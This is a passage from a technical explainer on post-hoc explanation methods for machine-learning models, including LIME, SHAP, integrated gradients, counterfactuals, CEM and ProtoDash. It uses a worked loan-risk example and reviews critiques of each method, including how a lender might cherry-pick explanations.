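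LIME is stable on some data. On small benchmark tables, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that standard LIME scored close to a perfect 1.0 for stability, but usually fit the target model less well than a tree-based version did. Stability was measured by cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest coefficients and so may miss changes in the smaller ones. Stability is also only a minimum requirement, because an explainer that always gave late payments as the reason would be perfectly stable even when it was wrong.

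### Copies that could not be real

Like partial dependence plots, LIME can test combinations of features that never occur, because it switches features off independently. The lender's network in the earlier example gives very high scores to late payments with low debt, a combination that none of its applicants has. With the same (1/3)^k weights as before, LIME's coefficient for late payments rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and its coefficient for high debt falls from 0.40 to −0.05. The refused applicant would be told that high debt had slightly helped, although no real applicant's score has changed.

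The value LIME substitutes for a missing component causes similar problems. Tan and colleagues point out that if LIME replaces patches with black, it may fail to highlight an important part of the image that is already black.

Several variants are designed to keep the copies realistic. DLIME uses real training cases instead of random samples, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that DLIME may approximate the model badly where training cases are few. MeLIME and SEGAL generate new cases that resemble the training data. These methods need data that someone with only black-box access may not have.

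Knab and colleagues list nearly 50 variants of LIME, including versions for sound, graphs and time series. About half have no public code, and many of the papers compare their method only with the original LIME, so it is hard to say which variant is best. Some variants replace the weighted sum with a more flexible model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, reports lower error than LIME on diabetes and wine data with three types of classifier. In the loan example, adding a single LD term to LIME's weighted sum would reproduce the model exactly at any kernel width. With 30 features, there would be 435 pairs of features to consider, and the explanation would soon stop being simple. SHAP, published in 2017, also uses a plain weighted sum but derives the weights from game theory, so the user doesn't have to choose a kernel width.

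## SHAP, 2017: dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, assigns each feature a number, using the numbers that satisfy a list of properties an attribution ought to have. The method dates back to 1953, when Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its players. SHAP treats the features of a case as the players and the model's output as the earnings.

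### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has n players and a function v, where v(S) is the amount that a subset S of the players could earn without the others. To find each player's share, let the players join one at a time and record how much the total rises when each one arrives. The Shapley value is that rise, averaged over every possible order of arrival:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

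The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out player i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S arrive before i.

In the loan model, SHAP divides the gap of 0.75 between the predictions for the refused applicant and an applicant with none of the three features. The three features can be added in six orders. Late payments add 0.20 in the three orders where they come before high debt and 0.60 in the other three, for an average of 0.40. High debt adds 0.50 when it comes after late payments and 0.10 when it comes before, for an average of 0.30. Short history always adds 0.05. The three shares sum to exactly 0.75.

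Changing one feature at a time had left the 0.40 from the interaction term either unassigned or counted twice. The Shapley value gives half of it to each of the two features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) proved in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* that the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the features involved. They considered this fair because the interaction would not exist if any of them were missing.

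They also set out four conditions and note that only the Shapley value meets them all. The shares add up to the total, two players who always contribute the same amount get the same share, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of their shares in each.

### The 2010 method

Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to fix a flaw in earlier explainers that changed one feature at a time. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is 1, and in this case both are 1. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so those explainers would give both features zero importance. The Shapley value is calculated from every subset of known features, including the empty subset, where both features are unknown. If all four possible inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75, and each feature gets half of the 0.25 difference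 between that average and the actual output.

Their method needs only black-box access to the model. To estimate feature i's share, it repeatedly draws a random order of the features and a random input. In each sample, it replaces the random input's values with the real case's values for every feature that comes before feature i in the order. It then runs the model twice, once with feature i's real value and once with its random value, and records the difference in output. Over many samples, the average difference approaches the Shapley value.

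In the worst case, with about 65,000 samples per feature, 99% of the estimates fall within 0.01 of the true value, however many features there are. In tests, about 1,000 were usually enough for a reasonably low error. But explaining one prediction of a slow model on a medical dataset with 279 features took more than an hour on a laptop.

### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods, including LIME and the 2010 sampling method, all explain a case with the same kind of weighted sum:

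g(z′) = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i z_i′

Here z_i′ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ_i is the feature's attribution, and φ_0 is the output with every feature absent. They then proposed three properties the attributions should have.

Local accuracy means that φ_0 and the attributions add up exactly to the model's output for the case. LIME's fit failed this, because it gave the refused applicant 0.825 instead of 0.85. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's attribution must not fall. For example, if the lender raised the interaction term from 0.40 to 0.50, the attribution for late payments could not fall, and under the Shapley value it would rise from 0.40 to 0.45.

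Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three properties. This is a strong result for anyone who accepts the properties, but it applies only after the analyst has defined "absent". Each definition gives a different v, with its own unique Shapley values. The theorem also assumes that an explanation should be one number per feature, which is why the 0.40 from the interaction is split between two scores and not shown separately.

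Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubted that the properties match what people want from an explanation. Lundberg and Lee had tested this on two small problems. In one, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. In the other, three men earned a profit equal to the highest of their scores. Online workers divided the credit, and their most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. But only 30 people answered the first problem and 52 the second. Their answers show that SHAP's division seems fair in games simple enough to work out by hand, which is evidence that it is plausible but not that it is faithful to the model.

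### The baseline decides the question

The loan calculation compared the refused applicant with someone who had none of the three features. Other comparisons give other attributions:

| Baseline | Baseline risk | Late payments | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| High debt only | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average over all eight applicants | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.025 |

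Every row is a correct set of Shapley values. The first explains why the applicant is riskier than someone with a clean record. The second explains why the applicant is riskier than someone else with high debt, so debt gets zero because both people have it. That zero would badly mislead an applicant who took it to mean that debt didn't matter, since paying down the debt would have secured the loan. A lender that wanted to hide its reliance on a feature could choose a baseline with the same value for that feature as the applicant.

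In practice, analysts often use a sample of real cases as the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists all zeros, the population average and, for images, a blurred copy. The choice of sample affects how much credit each input gets. If the sample contains only professional basketball players, a tall player's height will get little credit, an example reflected in the subtitle of Molnar's 2025 post on background data, "why height doesn't matter in the NBA". An attribution published without its baseline is therefore hard to interpret.

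### Why the calculation is slow, and two ways to speed it up

Computing an exact Shapley value requires evaluating v for every subset of features, so m features require 2^m evaluations (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022, *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*). The loan model needs eight, and a model with 30 features needs more than a billion. If the baseline is a sample of cases, each evaluation requires running the model on every case in the sample.

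Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a regression like LIME's, but with no complexity penalty and with a different kernel:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

M is the number of features, k is the number switched on, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the fit to match the model exactly for the baseline and for the case itself. For the loan model, each of the other six copies has a weight of 1/3, so the fit gives late payments the single number that is as close as possible to both 0.20 and 0.60, which is 0.40.

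With 30 features, a copy with one feature switched on has a weight of 0.033, while one with 15 switched on has a weight of less than a billionth. Kernel SHAP can therefore sample mostly copies with very few or very many features on, and in Lundberg and Lee's tests it needed fewer model runs than plain sampling to reach similar accuracy. The kernel is symmetric, so a copy with only one feature on has the same weight as a copy with only one off. Unlike LIME, SHAP therefore doesn't give more weight to inputs near the case it explains.

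Pelegrina and colleagues reduce the computation further by assuming that features interact only in small groups. If they interact only in pairs, 30 features need 465 parameters instead of a billion. The method also reports a score for each pair. For late payments and high debt, that score would be the missing 0.40.

Lundberg and collaborators next developed Tree SHAP, an exact method for decision trees. Whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the few features on the path to it. Tree SHAP handles each leaf separately and counts the relevant subsets by size instead of listing them. Its computing time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth, not exponentially with the number of features. For example, a loan tree that splits on late payments and then debt has at most two features on any path, so 28 unused features would add almost no work. For a model made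 of hundreds of trees, the software adds up each feature's values across the trees, as Shapley's fourth condition allows.

### Integrated gradients

Neural networks have no leaves to count, but someone with white-box access can use their gradients. Mukund Sundararajan and collaborators proposed integrated gradients in 2017. Instead of switching features on one at a time, the method moves all of them together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x, and adds up each feature's effect on the way:

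IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

On the loan model's line, the gradient for late payments is 0.20 + 0.40α, which averages to 0.40. High debt gets 0.30 and short history 0.05, the same as their Shapley values. In practice, the software averages the gradient at points along the line. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every feature, so the method stays fast even for an image with thousands of pixels.

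The agreement with the Shapley values depends on the scores the formula gives impossible applicants, such as one with half a late payment. Replacing LD with L²D would not change any real applicant's score, since 1² is 1 and 0² is 0, but integrated gradients would then give late payments 0.47 and high debt 0.23. Integrated gradients can therefore explain two models differently even when they give every real applicant the same score.

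Integrated gradients also need a baseline. The formula multiplies by x_i − x_i′, the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black baseline hides important black pixels, as it can in LIME. Sarpong and Commey describe variants that follow other paths from the baseline to the input, including paths that a generative model defines.

### What should replace an absent feature?

When a sample of real cases serves as the baseline, the analyst has to decide how to fill in the absent features. One option is to draw them from the sample without regard to the features already known. The other is to draw them only from cases that match the known features:

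Independent: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest)

Conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over cases where X_S = x_S

Here x_S stands for the known values and X_rest for the values drawn for the other features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions are equal only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it by assuming independence to simplify the computation.

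Suppose the earlier lender uses either the loan formula or the neural network that differs from it only by giving very high scores to applicants with late payments and low debt. Half of the lender's applicants have both late payments and high debt, and the other half have neither. Half of each group has a short credit history.

| Attribution for the refused applicant | Late payments | High debt | Short history |
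|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, loan formula | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Independent, neural network | 0.35 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Conditional, either model | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.025 |

Supporters of conditioning can point to the second row, where high debt has lost all its credit because of the network's scores for people who don't exist. The conditional version runs the model only on realistic cases, so it gives the same answer for both models.

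The argument for independence is that conditioning can credit a feature the model never uses. Suppose the model gives a risk of 0.80 to anyone with late payments and 0.20 to everyone else, and ignores debt. Because debt perfectly predicts late payments in this lender's data, the conditional version gives each feature 0.15, while the independent version gives late payments 0.30 and debt nothing. *The Explanation Game* criticises SHAP's formulation for giving substantial credit to features that play no role in the model.

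Each version seems right for a different purpose. A developer checking which inputs the model uses would want the independent version. An auditor may be more interested in what a feature reveals about the output, even if the model gets that information through other inputs. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, cite complaints in 2019 that women received lower Apple Card credit limits than similar men, although gender was not an explicit input. The independent version would assign gender a value of zero here. Neither version shows what would happen if a person changed one feature, because that might change others, as when paying off a debt affects future payments. Kumar and colleagues argue that fixing the mathematical problems of Shapley attributions requires causal reasoning of this kind.

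Assuming that features are independent also makes SHAP easier to compute. Cickovic and Serafino, who review models at the Bank of England, note that conditional SHAP requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, which takes a lot of computation and is fragile when there are many features. To test how correlation affects the usual methods, they generated 500 pairs of datasets, one with independent features and one with correlated features, and trained four types of model on each. SHAP and three other methods ranked the independent features almost perfectly. When the features were correlated, the methods' typical agreement with the true ranking fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect, although the median correlation was only about 0.20.

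Those numbers matter to anyone who uses SHAP to learn about the world, but they don't cleanly measure how faithfully SHAP explains a model. The true ranking came from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained models. If a model learned the wrong weights, a faithful explanation of it would also have scored badly.

### From single cases to a global ranking

Analysts often combine the SHAP values of many cases into a single ranking of features. Before SHAP, *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) similarly pooled feature contributions from a whole training set to find the most important variables.

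The usual way to measure an input's overall importance is to drop the minus signs from its SHAP values and then average them across applicants. For the eight loan applicants, this gives 0.20 for late payments, 0.15 for high debt and 0.025 for short history. If the signs were kept, the values would cancel out. Late payments, measured against the average of all eight applicants, get 0.25 or 0.15 for people who have them and −0.25 or −0.15 for people who don't, which averages to zero.

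The ranking is reasonable, but it no longer shows whether a feature raises or lowers the risk, and it doesn't show that the lender refuses only people with both problems. It can also give a low rank to a feature that matters a great deal to a few people. A feature that adds 0.50 to the risk for 2% of applicants and nothing for the rest would average 0.01, below short history, which never changes a decision. A plot of the individual values would show those applicants as outliers.

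### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

A group of researchers in formal logic, among them Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, has argued since 2023 that exact SHAP scores can be misleading, and not only the approximations. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example. A model has two yes/no features, A and B, and all four inputs are equally likely:

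| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1. Since A = 1 guarantees an output of 1, B makes no difference. Yet A gets a SHAP score of 0 and B gets 0.25. Learning A first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but learning it after B lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and the two effects cancel. B gets credit for its effect when A is 0, even though A is 1 here. Using the single baseline A = 0, B = 0 doesn't help, because A then gets 0.5 and B gets 1.

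The critics call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, as late payments and high debt guarantee the loan refusal. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for every even number of features, starting at four, there are yes/no models for which SHAP gives a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a nonzero score. The critics have also built examples with smooth, continuous models.

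One reply is that SHAP and relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that a score of zero for the only feature that matters is wrong under any ordinary reading of "importance". Both points seem correct. The scores of 0 and 0.25 accurately describe how the expected output changes as features become known, but few users would read them that way, and someone who ignored A because of its zero would make a serious mistake.

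How often this happens with real models is less clear. *Explainability is Not a Game* uses an example whose output values were deliberately picked to produce misleading scores. Other researchers defend SHAP by its record in science and business. Létoffé and colleagues quote one such defence, which mentions more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want the most important conclusions that rest on SHAP reassessed. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many criticisms of explainers as a guide for research but argues that people should not stop using methods because they are imperfect.

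The critics' correction keeps the Shapley value but changes v, setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output and to 0 otherwise. In the small example, A then gets 1 and B gets 0. According to the 2024 version of *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, these scores are at least as hard to compute exactly as the originals, so the critics' 2026 tool, nuSHAP, estimates them. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. The 2025 version (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva) also describes changes to existing SHAP software that remove some of the known flaws with little loss of speed.

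Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 on a small flower dataset, 0.37 on census incomes and 0 on images of digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the flower data but fair for several of the others. The comparison shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, but it can't show which ranking is better, because nuSHAP is built on the critics' definition of relevance.

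The correction also loses information about the size of each feature's effect. For the refusal, late payments and high debt get 0.5 each and short history gets 0, which is a good summary. But for the exact risk score of 0.85, all three features are necessary, so each gets one third, even though short history adds only 0.05. The user can avoid this by treating scores within 0.05 of each other as the same, but then has to choose that tolerance, much as a LIME user has to choose a kernel width.

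## Explaining by contrast and by example, 2017 to 2019

A list of SHAP values shows the refused applicant how much each feature raised the risk, but not what to change. A counterfactual explanation states the change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a customer who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. Ideally, a counterfactual changes the input as little as possible.

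"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" (2017) interprets the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as containing no binding right to an explanation, but argues that companies should offer counterfactuals anyway. A counterfactual can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without the company having to disclose how its model works.

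### Searching for the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model's weights fixed and adjust the case. They look for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the original case x. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

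MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far its values typically lie from their median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies a lot from person to person. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

If the eight loan applicants are equally common, every feature has a MAD of 0.5 and switching any feature adds 2 to the distance. The refused applicant could clear either the late payments or the debt, and the distance gives no reason to prefer one. The formula also fails for any yes/no feature that fewer than half of the applicants have, because that feature's MAD is zero.

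The choice of distance matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their college grades, their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For one student, three distances gave these results:

| | College grade average | LSAT score | Race |
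|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The unscaled distance led to an impossible grade average, because grades have a much narrower range than exam scores, so large changes in grades counted as small. All three counterfactuals changed the student's race, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on it. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways to change the decision.

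They also warned against relying on this search when the inputs are images. Changing a few pixels slightly can flip a classifier's answer, but the altered picture is slightly unlike any real one. The solution has to be close to the original and also, in their terms, come from a possible world.

### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

IBM's Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) tries to keep its changes realistic and explains a decision in two parts. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features whose presence is enough for the decision. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of features that must stay absent, because adding them would change the decision. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) took the idea from medicine in *Explanations based on the Missing*. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and a doctor settles on flu partly because the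 patient has no chills and isn't bringing up phlegm.

To find a pertinent negative, CEM searches for the addition δ that minimises

c · f_neg(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

f_neg(δ) = max(score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ)

Both scores in f_neg are the target model's scores for the altered case x + δ. The term falls as another class's score rises relative to the original class's, until the other class leads by κ, a margin the user sets. The constant c controls how much changing the class matters compared with the other terms.

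The two middle terms keep the addition small. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and penalising it pushes most of them to exactly zero. ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of their squares, which discourages any single large change.

The last term penalizes unrealistic inputs. AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress examples and rebuild them. It rebuilds inputs well when they resemble its training examples and badly when they don't, so a large rebuilding error suggests that x + δ doesn't look like real data. Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to zero when they have no good autoencoder.

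Consider the loan applicant with late payments and nothing else, whom the lender approves at a risk of 0.30. Let the score for refusal be the risk and the score for approval be one minus the risk. With c = 10, β = 0.1, κ = 0 and no autoencoder, the possible additions cost:

| Addition | Risk | Class term | Size terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Short history | 0.35 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
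| High debt | 0.80 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| High debt and short history | 0.85 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

High debt is the pertinent negative, so the explanation is that the lender approved the applicant because they did not have high debt. With c = 1, adding nothing would give the lowest objective value, 0.40, and the search would choose it. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore start with a small c and multiply it by ten whenever the search fails to change the class.

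For a pertinent positive, CEM keeps part of the case and blanks out the rest. Now δ is the part it keeps:

c · f_pos(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

f_pos(δ) = max(highest score of any other class − score of the original class, −κ)

The model scores δ alone, so the first term is low when the kept part is enough for the original class. For the refused applicant with all three features, late payments and high debt give a risk of 0.80 without the short history. Neither is enough for a refusal by itself, so the two together are the pertinent positive. This matches the lender's actual rule, but CEM tests the kept features only with everything else blank, which is a weaker requirement than the guarantee SHAP's critics ask for.

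The loan model also shows two gaps in CEM's explanations. An applicant with none of the three features gets the loan, so the pertinent positive for every approval is empty. The refused applicant has no pertinent negative, because CEM can only add features and this applicant already has all of them. Clearing the debt would reverse the refusal, but CEM can't find that change because it removes a feature. It could if the lender recorded "low debt" as the feature instead. CEM's explanations therefore depend on how the designer codes the data.

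CEM searches by gradient descent. At each step it also shrinks every change slightly towards zero and clips values to the allowed range. It needs the target model's gradients, and Arya and colleagues class it as a white-box method. Small steps suit pixels better than yes/no features. For the applicant with only late payments, the search would stop at a debt value of 0.4, where the risk reaches 0.50, but debt is a yes/no feature that can only be 0 or 1.

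### Digits, invoices and brain scans

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tried CEM on a network that classified handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. For a 3, the pertinent positive was a set of pixels that still looked like a 3, and the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. A similar line turned a 4 into a 9. The autoencoder made the highlighted strokes thicker and easier to recognise.

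The second target model rated invoices at a large corporation as low, medium or high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor but was for a type of goods that is easy to manipulate. The pertinent negative was the vendor's absence from government lists of suspect businesses, and an expert agreed that the company would have blocked the invoice if the vendor had been listed. Experts reviewed explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6% of LIME's explanations and 88.2% of those from layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back to its inputs. One invoice is about two percentage points, so the pertinent positives beat LRP by roughly one invoice. The experts' approval shows that the explanations were plausible but doesn't establish that they were faithful to the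 model.

The third model classified people as autistic or not from scans showing which brain regions are active together. Dhurandhar and colleagues explained ten of its decisions. For four of the five people it classified as autistic, the pertinent positives mostly involved the visual network. For all five, the pertinent negatives mostly involved the default mode network, a set of regions that other studies had linked to autism. However, the model did only a little better than guessing, with about 61% accuracy on data split almost evenly between the two groups, so the explanations' agreement with neuroscience is weak evidence about the model.

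On all three datasets, every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. This was nearly guaranteed, because CEM keeps only solutions that meet these conditions. One company later gave CEM a more practical trial by using it on customer complaints.

### CEM-MAF: adding a concept to a photograph

In an image of a digit on a black background, adding something means brightening a pixel. A colour photograph has no blank value equivalent to black, and brightening its pixels may produce nothing a person would recognise. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced CEM-MAF, a variant of CEM that defines addition in terms of concepts such as "wearing lipstick" or "high cheekbones".

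For each concept i, a function g_i gives a higher value when the concept is more clearly present. For photographs of celebrities, these functions were classifiers trained on labelled attributes. An image generator keeps the altered picture x′ realistic, and the search changes the generator's internal code for the picture, not the pixels directly. The objective includes a new penalty,

γ Σ_i max(g_i(x) − g_i(x′), 0)

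which is positive only if a concept has become weaker. Other terms limit the number of added concepts, push the picture into a different class and keep it close to the original. Pertinent positives are still pieces of the original image.

One explanation for a face classified as not smiling was the absence of high cheekbones. The researchers had no labelled concepts for skin lesions, so they used features that a network had learned without labels, such as size and roundness. The classifier called one lesion a melanoma but would have called it an ordinary mole if it had been rounder, which fits the fact that melanomas tend to be asymmetrical.

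CEM-MAF's rule against removing concepts is only a penalty, so the search can break it. In one example it removed a woman's fringe, a violation that Luss and colleagues acknowledge. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) reports that tuning CEM-MAF takes elaborate, resource-intensive experiments, and that its pertinent negatives don't lie on the boundary between classes. The changes they show may therefore be larger than necessary.

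On the faces, CEM-MAF's pertinent positives used an average of 16 image patches, compared with 75 for LIME. The classifier always predicted the original class when given only CEM-MAF's patches, but did so only 30% of the time with LIME's. LIME isn't designed to find patches that are sufficient alone, so it was likely to do worse on this test.

Luss and colleagues also asked 200 people working in information technology to rate how useful they found explanations of the face classifier. CEM-MAF scored slightly higher than LIME and Grad-CAM, a method that draws heatmaps. Most of the lead came from the pertinent negatives, perhaps because they were shown as text and the other explanations as highlighted pictures. The study didn't test whether participants could predict what the classifier would do.

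### ProtoDash: choosing representative cases

A loan officer may learn more from earlier applicants than from a list of changes. ProtoDash, by Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, chooses a small set of real cases, called prototypes, and gives each one a weight. It looks for a weighted set whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the data it represents. The measure of closeness is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two groups through the similarities between their members. Minimising it is the same as maximising

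Σ_j w_j μ_j − ½ Σ_j Σ_k w_j w_k K_jk, with every w_j ≥ 0

K_jk is the similarity between candidates j and k, μ_j is candidate j's average similarity to the data, and w_j is its weight. The first sum rewards candidates that resemble the data, and the second penalises choosing candidates that resemble each other. Weights can't be negative because a person would struggle to interpret a prototype with a negative weight.

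Checking every possible set would take too long, so ProtoDash adds one prototype at a time. At each step it takes the candidate with the highest value of

μ_j − Σ_k K_jk w_k

and then recalculates all the weights. The subtraction removes credit for whatever the existing prototypes already cover.

Suppose a lender wants two prototypes for ten past applicants. Six had none of the three features, three had late payments and high debt, and one had all three. Let the similarity between two applicants start at 1 and halve for each feature on which they differ. The scores are then:

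| Candidate | First score | Score after the first pick | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the features | 0.69 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Late payments and high debt | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| All three features | 0.33 | 0.24 | Not chosen |

ProtoDash first picks someone with none of the features. A second such person would add nothing, so it next picks someone with late payments and high debt. Only 30% of applicants match that prototype exactly, but it gets a weight of 0.35 because it also partly represents the person with all three features.

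Gurumoorthy and colleagues proved that this shortcut always achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible value, though the fraction depends on the data. They also compared ProtoDash with a slower version that fully evaluates each candidate before choosing. On data from a large retailer, ProtoDash was more than three times faster and almost as accurate.

In the retail test, the researchers chose as prototypes about 1.5 million regular customers who best represented the members of a loyalty programme. A model trained on the members and these prototypes predicted spending better than one trained on all the customers. Of the 100 prototypes with the highest weights, 83 joined the programme the following year. That is far better than chance, since the researchers knew of only 9,878 regular customers, out of tens of millions, who had joined the year before. But the prototypes also visited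 the website unusually often and spent a lot, so a list of the most active shoppers might have done well too.

In a test on handwritten digits, ProtoDash chose from images of all ten digits to represent a dataset containing only one. Almost all the images it picked showed the right digit. In a third test, on 40 US health questionnaires, it found that answers about early childhood best represented answers about income. Gurumoorthy and colleagues describe this as early childhood affecting income, but matching distributions can't establish a cause.

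### One case or a whole dataset

None of those tests explained a model's decisions. To explain one with ProtoDash, an analyst replaces the data to be represented with a single case and limits the candidate prototypes to past cases that the model put in the same class. The algorithm stays the same, but the average similarity μ_j becomes the similarity to that one case, so the first prototype is the closest match and later ones tend to resemble the case in other ways.

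IBM's credit tutorial for AI Explainability 360 does this with real applications for home equity loans and a small neural network that is right 72% of the time. For one applicant the network rated a bad risk, the first of five prototypes has 78% of the weight. The others are much less similar:

| | Applicant | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 | Prototype 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weight | – | 78% | 8% | 6% |
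| Balance on credit cards and similar debt, as % of limit | 57 | 31 | 232 | 65 |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | 5 | 0 | 1 | 66 |

The network may have rejected the second prototype for owing more than twice the credit limit and the third for the 66 inquiries, but neither reason fits the applicant. The tutorial presents this variety as an advantage over an ordinary search for the nearest cases, because a loan officer sees several reasons that could justify a refusal. But the calculation doesn't show which reason applied to this applicant. ProtoDash uses the model only to sort past cases into classes, so two models that assign the same classes for different reasons would get identical explanations.

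The loan model has the same problem with approvals. It approves someone with late payments because their debt is low, and someone with high debt because they have no late payments. Either could serve as a prototype for the other.

Arya and colleagues added a score for each feature to help users read a prototype:

θ_j = exp(−|x_j − x′_j| / σ_j)

Here x′ is the prototype and σ_j is the standard deviation of feature j. They call this feature importance, but it measures only how closely the two cases match. A feature that the model ignores would get the maximum score of 1 if both people had the same value for it. The officer can fairly read a prototype as a precedent, but would need another method, such as a pertinent positive, to learn whether the model treated the two cases alike for the same reason.

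### Too many counterfactuals to choose from

Counterfactuals depend on the model's behaviour, but there are usually many of them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual with a common type of model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one credit applicant and got widely varying answers.

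This gives a lender room to hide things. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual changes two features, making her a man who earns €28,000. Another changes three, giving her a permanent job, €1,000 more income and one more year of age. The lender has to reveal that gender matters if the best explanation is the one that changes the fewest features. But the second counterfactual is slightly closer after scaling, at a distance of 1.025 against 1.044, so a rule that picks the shortest distance would leave gender out. Both rules are respectable, so a lender could look at the results before choosing a rule.

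Hinns and colleagues found that deliberate selection of counterfactuals was very hard to detect, even with full access to the procedure, because ordinary variation between counterfactuals often exceeded the effect of selection. They recommend requiring lenders to commit to a standard, reproducible procedure in advance. This seems right because it removes the choice, so auditors don't have to infer the motive behind it.

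Another reply is to give people several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues suggested this from the start, and *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reviews methods for generating varied sets. The refused applicant would then hear about both the debt and the late payments. An honest lender can explain more this way, but a dishonest one can still leave out the revealing counterfactuals. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, add that enough counterfactuals would reveal the whole model, which lenders want to avoid.

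They also compare counterfactuals with the principal reasons, usually no more than four, that US law already requires lenders to give when they refuse a loan. "With lower debt, you would have been approved" is good advice for the applicant, but it is incomplete as a justification because it doesn't mention the late payments that counted just as much towards the refusal.

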